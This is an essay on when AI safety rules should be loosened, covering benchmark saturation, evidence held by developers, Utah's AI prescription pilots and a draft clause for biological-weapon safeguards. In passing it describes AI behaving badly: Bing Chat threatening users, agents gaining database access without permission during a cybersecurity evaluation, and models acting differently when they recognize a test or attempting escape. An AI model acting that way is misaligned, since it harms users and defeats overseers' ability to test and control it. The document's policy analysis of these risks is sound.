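A well-run two-year cancer study in rats remains useful for decades. Most AI benchmarks, by contrast, saturate within years or even months, as leading models come to score too close to full marks to be told apart. The mathematician Terence Tao predicted that the problems in one benchmark, FrontierMath, would remain hard for AI for at least several years. But Kolt and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3 soon solved more than 25 percent of them, up from 2 percent for earlier models.

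The formula that Ho and colleagues use for benchmark scores shows why saturation matters for safety:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. Suppose a is 3 and a model becomes dangerous once C exceeds D by 2. A model 1 unit above D is well short of danger but already scores 95 percent, while a model at the danger level scores 99.8 percent. A few badly written questions would be enough to hide the difference. A score of 20 percent could show that a model is safe, but a score of 95 percent can't, even if the model is safe.

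Developers justify releasing their models partly by putting an upper bound on the risk. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that benchmarks may soon no longer provide that bound. METR has also warned that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

If no available test can show that a model is safe, nobody can meet a conditional ratchet's requirement for loosening, and it works like a full ratchet. For MEK, which had no standard cancer study, the EPA could at least reason from the shape of the molecule. Nobody can reliably make a similar inference for AI, because a model's specific abilities remain hard to predict even when its overall error falls smoothly.

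A legislature might prefer a number that everyone can check, such as a lower limit on pretraining loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that developers could game such a limit. A company could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would be high and it would look weaker than it was. They still consider a number harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

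### Evidence in developers' hands

Chemical companies know more about their products than regulators do, so the European Union made them submit data before they could sell those products. The same reasoning applies to AI developers. Anthropic acknowledges in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world can't see inside AI labs, and it plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

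But outsiders can check a chemical company's work more easily. Anyone with a laboratory can buy a solvent and repeat the toxicity test, whereas only the developer can grant access to an unreleased model. A toxicology study also rarely helps a competitor make a more toxic solvent, but findings about AI can help competitors. That was Anthropic's reason for redacting much of what METR had learned about the pace of the company's research.

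Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about hazards. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in early 2023 and that Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong. The paper also quotes legal advice that warns companies against putting product dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer might use the document in court.

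A full ratchet could make this worse. Suppose a developer that reports a dangerous fault has to run extra monitoring at $2 million a year. If the regulator can lift the requirement after two years, once the fault is fixed, reporting costs the company $4 million. If the requirement can never end, reporting costs $20 million over ten years. The maximum fine in New York for a first violation is $1 million, so a cynical company might stay silent in either case, but the ratchet strengthens that incentive by making reporting five times as expensive. A restriction that depends on companies' candor therefore needs either much larger penalties for concealment or a way to release a company that fixes its problem.

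### Harm that nobody can undo

Druzin and colleagues base their case for early regulation on irreversible harm, above all human extinction. They claim only that nobody can confidently dismiss extinction, not that experts consider it likely. Because lasting harm is expected to do more damage, a government should act on a lower probability of it, with or without a ratchet.

Most uses of AI are easier to reverse than the publication of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter or withdraw the model the same day. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone can copy them and no regulator can retrieve every copy. A government that wrongly allowed a dangerous hosted model for a week could correct most of its mistake, but a mistake about publication would last as long as people kept using the weights. This is a good reason to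 require stronger evidence before loosening a rule on publication than before loosening one on hosted access.

Kolt and colleagues point out that lockdowns and border closures work best early in a pandemic, when officials know least about the disease, and may do little once it has spread. If AI hazards behave the same way, governments should sometimes act on little evidence. But they should also be able to lift measures that come too late to work, which a full ratchet would prevent. For example, restricting a capability that is already freely available may do almost nothing except burden the companies that comply.

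### Restrictions that hold back defense

Unlike most solvents, an AI model can protect people from someone else's use of the same model. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help a criminal break in or help the software's owner fix the flaws first.

Suppose a government restricts this ability. In the first year, the restriction prevents 60 attacks but stops defenders from finding flaws that lead to 20 others, for a net reduction of 40. A year later, criminals can get a similar model elsewhere. The restriction now prevents only 10 attacks, while it stops defenders who obey it from preventing 30. On balance it now adds 20 attacks a year, even though nobody has learned that the model is any safer.

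A full ratchet on the wording of the restriction would keep it in place. A clause that protected people's actual safety might let officials lift it, since lifting it would leave people better protected. They would still have to show that the balance had changed, which would be difficult because nobody can directly count the attacks a restriction prevented or the flaws defenders would have found without it.

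### How three early fears turned out

Evidence about AI and hacking grew very quickly. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, says that risks that were hypothetical a year earlier had become serious and documented. Models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained access to outside databases without permission. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face involved OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. METR later investigated how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated.

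Suppose a government had required developers in 2024 to isolate agents during hacking tests, and had protected the requirement with a full ratchet. Companies might have called it a false alarm by 2025, and the ratchet would have kept it in force until events showed why it was needed, as supporters of ratchets hope. But an isolation standard written for the agents of 2024 might not have contained those of 2026. The government might then have needed a stricter standard after the incident, which it could have adopted without a ratchet. Knowing that it could never undo the requirement might also have kept the government from acting in 2024, when the hazard still looked speculative.

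The danger that AI will help people make biological weapons is still disputed. Casper and colleagues recount that in 2024 Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed a California safety bill, arguing that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties or creating harmful weapons. Within a year, Anthropic had added safeguards because it could no longer rule out that a model would help a novice make such weapons. The lack of recorded harm is weak evidence about a rare catastrophe, and Anthropic's failure to rule out the danger is only weak evidence that it is real.

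A full ratchet would keep the filters on biology questions during the dispute and after it ended. If models really can help a novice, keeping the filters permanently would be a valuable protection against commercial pressure. If they can't, the filters would needlessly hinder legitimate researchers. With 5 million legitimate biology questions a week and a filter that wrongly refuses one in 500, researchers would meet 10,000 refusals a week. Developers could still gather evidence by testing unfiltered models in controlled trials, but under a full ratchet nobody could use it to remove the filters.

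OpenAI lowered its own estimate of the danger from GPT-2. In February 2019 it withheld the largest version because people might use it to mass-produce convincing fake text. It released that version in November, after finding no strong evidence that people were misusing the smaller ones. A full ratchet on GPT-2 alone would have done little damage, because better models soon replaced it. But a ratchet on every model that could write at least as well as GPT-2 would now restrict practically every language model in use. AI-written spam did spread later, but that doesn't show the restriction should have stayed, because withholding GPT-2 would not have stopped other developers from building similar models.

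### Making developers prove safety

Some people would put the burden of proof on developers before they release a powerful model. Druzin and colleagues come close to this position. They cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

A survey shows that informed people are worried, but it does not measure the hazard. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, go further and call estimates of the probability of such a catastrophe meaningless, because there are no past cases to check them against. If they are right, the burden of proof matters even more, because whoever bears it will usually lose when there is no agreed probability to compare against a threshold.

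Putting the burden on developers makes sense where they hold the evidence and a mistake would be permanent, but it is difficult to decide how much proof to require. If a developer runs a test n times without a failure, it can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 clean trials, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would allow 30,000 failures a day in a system used 100 million times a day. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about 3 million clean trials, and they would have to resemble real use.

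Proving safety may be feasible when the failure is common and obvious, since computers can run millions of tests. It is much harder when the failure is a rare attempt to escape control, especially if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. A strict duty to prove safety could then amount to a ban. Some people would welcome a ban on the most dangerous models, but a legislature that wants one should say so openly rather than set a standard of proof that companies cannot meet.

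Anthropic's recent proposals put more of the burden on government. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*, reports that the company wants California to be able to ask a court to block a model that poses a serious risk. The state would presumably have to persuade the judge. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the company's draft federal bill would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A high threshold protects against false alarms, but the government would have to meet it with evidence that the developer mostly controls.

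### Letting rules follow the evidence

Others want the strictness of a rule to depend on the evidence behind it. In a 2024 article that Casper and colleagues quote, Rishi Bommasani and 16 coauthors wrote that the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". Many people who take this view still want governments to act in the meantime, through testing before release, more disclosure by companies and legal protection for outside researchers.

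The principle that more committal policies need stronger evidence counts against full ratchets more than against early rules, because few policies are more committal than a rule that nobody may ever loosen. A government can reasonably adopt a requirement on weaker evidence if it can repeal it the next year. The principle also supports requiring good evidence before loosening a rule if the loosening would be hard to reverse, as with allowing the publication of model weights.

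A common proposal is to regulate only the "marginal risk" of AI, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing technology. The investor Martin Casado argues that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand this added risk. The comparison is sensible because it avoids blaming AI for what anyone could already do with a search engine. But the choice of baseline can decide the outcome. Suppose each new model raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous task by 10 percent compared with the previous model. After ten releases, the chance has grown by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. A regulator who always compares a model with the previous one would see only a small increase each time and never find a reason to act.

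### When demanding evidence first delays it

Casper and colleagues argue that requiring strong evidence before any regulation is adopted favors inaction and makes the evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to disclose, researchers study what is easy to measure, and there is no record of an unprecedented disaster until it happens. They note that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for years.

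These examples show that an industry can abuse a demand for evidence, but not how often such a demand is mistaken. Tobacco and fossil fuels are well-known cases because the hazards proved real. The complaint that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to industry does not refute the article's argument, though readers should have known about those ties.

More usefully, Casper and colleagues separate two kinds of rule. "Substantive" regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for instance by banning the deployment of a certain model. "Process" regulation governs how developers work, for instance by making them register models, assess risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because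 those rules produce the missing information. They list 15 process measures and found that by February 2025 the United States had fully adopted only one, a government AI institute.

A full ratchet is also less harmful for reporting duties than for bans. An unnecessary reporting duty leaves companies with some pointless paperwork, while an unnecessary ban can deprive people of a useful system for years. Casper and colleagues defend compute thresholds on similar grounds, since a company that crosses one by accident may only have to file a form. They call this downside practically negligible, which is fair for a single form but less so for 15 duties that can only grow. Even a reporting duty can go out of date. A developer might have to keep publishing results from a benchmark on which every model scores 99 percent, leaving its staff less time for a more informative test.

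### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report (second edition, February 2026), an assessment by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". AI changes faster than researchers can study it, so a government that acts early may choose the wrong measure, while one that waits may leave the public exposed. Singer and colleagues present California's SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma, because it requires companies to disclose evidence that the state can use to write better rules later.

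This approach will work only if the evidence is informative and covers the right models. If developers can redact the most important findings, or if a growing share of capable models is trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the state may learn less about the systems it most needs to understand than about others.

Singer and colleagues warn that acting too soon "risks entrenching ineffective policies". Early action is less risky when officials are free to loosen a policy that proves ineffective, and a full ratchet on a specific AI safeguard removes that freedom. Supporters of the ratchet can reply that companies with a great deal of money at stake will use the same freedom to weaken safeguards that work. The cyber evidence of 2026 gives them some support, since a sensible precaution could have looked excessive a year earlier.

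## Designs between a full ratchet and none

Legislators who fear both outdated safeguards and pressure from companies can make a rule harder to loosen without making it permanent. They can do this in several ways, most of which can be combined.

### Outcomes and substitutes

A law can protect a result and leave officials free to change the limit meant to achieve it. US limits on particles in the air show why this freedom matters. The EPA first limited total suspended particles because the early concern was visible black smoke. Later studies linked illness mainly to smaller particles, so the agency switched to limiting those under 10 micrometers across, then those under 2.5. A full ratchet on the first limit would have kept companies paying to control coarse dust that mattered less.

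An AI rule could likewise require that no more than 1 in 100 attempts to misuse a model succeed, without specifying a filter. Officials could then retire a test that had become outdated as models improved. But the success rate depends on which attempts are chosen. Suppose expert testers succeed in 10 of 500 attempts, or 2 percent, so the model fails. If the developer persuades officials to add 500 clumsy attempts that never work, the rate falls to 1 percent and the model passes.

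A law can also let a company replace one safeguard with another that protects people equally well, as the EU now allows where product law has matching duties. This keeps the law from locking in one technology, but small losses can add up. Suppose the original filter blocks 95 percent of attempts, and the regulator accepts any substitute within 2 points of the safeguard it replaces. After five replacements, protection could fall to 85 percent. Comparing every substitute with the original would prevent this.

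Two safeguards that are equally effective on average can also fail in different cases. Checking users' identities deters anonymous strangers but does little against a malicious employee with a verified account, whereas a filter applies equally to both.

### A period without loosening

A legislature can forbid loosening a rule for a fixed time after it takes effect. This protects the rule while it is new, when companies have spent little on complying and have the most to gain from repeal. It also reassures companies that comply early that the rule won't be repealed soon afterward.

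In the solvent model, a full ratchet over ten periods helped the public only if the probability p that the hazard was real was at least 61 percent. A lock that ends one period after the facts are known keeps an unnecessary rule in place for one extra period instead of nine. If a later government would have wrongly lifted the rule in that period, the lock helps the public when 57p > 10(1 − p), or when p exceeds about 15 percent. It also discourages early action much less, because the threshold for adopting the rule is 9.5 percent, compared with 34 percent under the full ratchet.

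Choosing how long to lock an AI safeguard against repeal is difficult. A two-year lock could outlast several generations of models, while a six-month lock might expire before the next election. Opponents can also prepare a repeal for the day the lock ends. A sensible lock would have an exception for safeguards that are causing harm, such as a restriction that mostly hinders defenders.

### Scheduled review and expiry

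When a rule reaches its review date, its opponents must act to end it if it continues by default, and its defenders must act to keep it if it expires by default, as under Executive Order 14270. The 1994 US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons and large magazines had a ten-year limit and ended in September 2004 because Congress did not renew it. Research had not settled whether the ban reduced gun deaths. If the law had continued by default, the same evidence and inaction by Congress would have left it in force.

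Expiry dates also create work. In 1976 Colorado passed the first general sunset law, which closed state agencies on set dates unless the legislature renewed them. Most other states followed, but several later suspended or repealed their laws, partly because the reviews took a lot of time and led to few closures.

Reviews are of little use without new evidence. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for US programs that both commit in advance to reopening a rule and gather new evidence for the review. Of the 32 initiatives they examined, only five did both. Six others were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept them. The highway safety agency studied the effects of its old rules, but the staff the researchers interviewed knew of no case where it had used the studies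 to adjust a rule. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) reports on a conference that discussed the same approach for newer technologies, including autonomous cars and synthetic biology.

The EPA's review of air quality standards, which Congress requires every five years, is the most developed of the five programs. The agency has often been late, and it began several reviews only after somebody sued. But the old standard stays in force during a review, and completed reviews have led the EPA to relax some standards as well as tighten others.

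McCray and colleagues also argue that a review date creates demand for research, whereas nobody has much reason to study whether a permanent rule is still justified. Before the planned reviews of the particle standard, Congress gave the EPA more research money than the agency had requested. If they are right, a full ratchet also discourages the research that might show a rule is out of date.

Agencies seldom volunteer for such reviews. Some officials told the researchers that they could hardly afford to write new rules, let alone re-examine old ones. A legislature that wants regular reviews therefore has to pay for them.

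### An independent body to certify the evidence

In all five programs, the people who assess the evidence are separate from those who decide whether to change the rule. This makes it harder for an agency to choose evidence that suits its plans. An outside panel might have objected to the perchlorate data that Judge Pan called biased.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, used to be part of the Department of Transportation. After cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10s in 1974, critics charged that the manufacturer, the aviation regulator and the White House had resisted the board's recommendations. Congress made the board independent the next year. It can only recommend changes, but by the time of the 2010 survey the responsible authorities had adopted over 80 percent of its more than 10,000 recommendations.

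A certifier's independence depends on money and access. The scientists who set American nutrition standards used to review them about every five years, with core funding from the National Institutes of Health. That funding ended in 1995, and they have since had to find sponsors for each review. The 2008 review of vitamin D and calcium needed nine government agencies as sponsors. An AI certifier would also need a legal right to test unreleased models, because developers hold most of the evidence. It would need deadlines too, because a body that never finishes its assessment can block loosening as effectively as a full ratchet.

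### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is testing another design, which loosens a rule in stages. The state normally requires a license to practice medicine. On October 5, 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes topical drugs for mild to moderate acne, choosing only from preapproved treatments.

Under the company's plan, as ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes it, two physicians approve each prescription for the first 100 patients before the patient gets it. The AI then prescribes directly for up to 500 patients, and a physician reviews every case afterward. In the last stage, physicians review 10 percent of prescriptions each month, along with every case involving a side effect or a referral to a doctor. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026)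 says the reviews are weekly rather than monthly.

To move to the next stage, the company must meet targets that include 95 percent agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and it needs written approval from the state. If the evidence is inconclusive, the stricter review continues. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the exemption expires after 12 months unless the parties extend it, and the ordinary licensing rules then apply again. Because the exemption expires rather than the rule, the burden falls on those who want less protection.

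The same agreement lets either side propose changes to the safety protocol, but every party must sign them. So the company can't loosen the protocol alone, and the state can't tighten it by amendment if the company refuses.

Two related pilots, both for renewing existing prescriptions, have larger review groups. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires physicians to check renewals for 250 patients in advance and for another 1,000 afterward, then a sample of 5 to 10 percent a month. The plan names the benchmarks but gives no pass marks, so it is unclear what result would justify moving to the next stage. The pilot with the company Legion does set pass marks. According to the office, Legion's system must agree with physicians on more than 98 percent of the first 250 requests and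 more than 99 percent of the next 1,000.

Utah's doctors have objected to how the state judges such evidence. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter about the Doctronic pilot. The board urged the state to suspend the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*, but the AI office declined. The state did involve board members in developing the Nolla pilot, its AI director told KSL in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) complains that staged pilots make human review "episodic rather than continuous". They are designed to do this, so the question is whether the early stages provide enough evidence to justify it.

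### What a clean record can prove

The 3/n bound for clean trials applies here too, if the cases are independent. After 100 cases without a serious error, the state can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of serious errors is below about 3 percent. After 500, the bound is about 0.6 percent.

A system with a true error rate of r still has a (1 − r)ⁿ chance of getting through n cases without a serious error:

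| True rate of serious errors | Chance of a clean record in 100 cases | Chance of a clean record in 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% |

The stages are good at catching a system that seriously harms one patient in 100 but would usually miss one that harms one in 1,000. Agreement with physicians is a looser test. A system that disagrees with them in 5 of the first 100 cases meets the 95 percent target, though its true rate of disagreement could be as high as 10 percent. Many of those disagreements may be harmless differences of opinion.

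The absence of serious adverse events in the first stage is also only evidence that the AI and the physicians are safe together, because physicians can stop a bad prescription before anyone uses it. The agreement rate is better evidence about the AI alone, provided that seeing its recommendation doesn't sway the physicians.

A low average error rate can also hide a high error rate in a small group. Suppose 1 patient in 50 has a rare condition that looks like acne. The first 100 cases would include about two such patients. Even if the AI handled both correctly, its error rate for that group could be as high as 78 percent. If it handled all ten such patients among 500 correctly, the rate could still be as high as 26 percent.

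Nolla's medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If none had contained a serious error and the cases resembled real patients, the upper bound on the serious error rate would be about 0.03 percent. But a test on past cases can't show how a patient will react to a new prescription.

These limits are tolerable for acne because the treatments are well understood, a mistake usually affects one person, and physicians can learn from it. Staged loosening works much less well for rare catastrophes. A system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster per use would probably pass both stages, and if a million people then used it once each, the expected number of disasters would be 100. The first failure could also be too destructive to learn from. Attempts at misuse, unlike acne cases, are also not independent. An attacker looks for the one request that works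 and can share it with thousands of others, so 500 ordinary users might reveal nothing about it.

Updates are a further problem because they raise the bound. If the developer changes the model after 300 of the 500 patients, only 200 cases involve the new version, and its bound is about 1.5 percent instead of 0.6 percent. If the developer updates the model every 100 patients, the bound for the current version never falls below 3 percent. The Doctronic plan includes regular updates and feeds clinical results back into training, but it counts patients from the start of the pilot, not from the latest update.

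A regulator could restart the stages after every update, but companies might then put off updates, including ones that improve safety. A better compromise is to rerun a large set of old cases on each new version and restart live review only if its answers differ noticeably from the previous version's. The rerun would miss changes in kinds of case that nobody had thought to include.

### A model clause

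The following draft applies to safeguards that stop AI models from helping people make biological weapons. The "certifier" is an independent scientific body with a legal right to test the models.

1. Baseline. A developer must keep the success rate of attempts to get prohibited help at or below 1 in 100. The certifier designs the attempts and updates them as models change. The developer may use any safeguard that meets this level.
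2. Tightening. The regulator may set a stricter level if credible evidence gives reasonable grounds to expect serious harm at the current one.
3. Loosening. Once the rule has been in force for 12 months, the regulator may exempt a model if the certifier is 95 percent confident that the model, without safeguards, raises a novice's chance of completing harmless stand-in laboratory tasks by less than 5 percentage points. The exemption covers verified researchers for the first six months, then everyone. It extends to an updated model only if the certifier finds that the relevant abilities have not grown.
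4. Cost. Developers fund the certifier through a levy based on revenue. The certifier chooses who runs each study and publishes every result, except details that would help someone cause harm.
5. Inconclusive evidence. The current level stays in force. Within three months the certifier must specify a study that could settle the question, and the levy pays for it. If no feasible study could do so, the legislature must vote within a year on whether to keep the rule.

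This is a conditional ratchet because reasonable grounds are enough to tighten the rule but not to loosen it. The vote at the end keeps it from becoming a full ratchet by accident if no study can meet the test for loosening.

Suppose first that the hazard has fallen. In an earlier trial, a model without safeguards raised novices' success rate from 10 to 22 percent. The developer then retrains the model without the most dangerous texts. In a new trial, 42 of 400 novices succeed with the model and 40 of 400 succeed with ordinary internet search. The difference is half a percentage point, and the certifier can be 95 percent confident that the true difference is below about 4 points. The model passes, so the regulator may exempt it from safeguards, starting with verified researchers, while other models keep theirs.

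Now suppose the evidence is merely missing. A second developer points out that nobody has ever used its model in an attack. It also cites a trial in which 4 of 40 novices succeeded with the model and 4 of 40 succeeded without it. The best estimate is that the model gives no help, but with so few people the true difference could be as large as 11 percentage points. The safeguards stay as they are, because the trial doesn't justify either loosening or tightening them. The certifier specifies a larger trial, with 400 people in each group, and the levy pays for it.

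Even in a trial that large, a completely harmless model would fail about one time in four by chance. The developer may also have released a more capable model by the time the results arrive, and would then have to start again. Doubling the permitted increase to 10 points would cut the necessary trial to about a quarter of the size, but it would allow exemptions for models that give novices substantial help.
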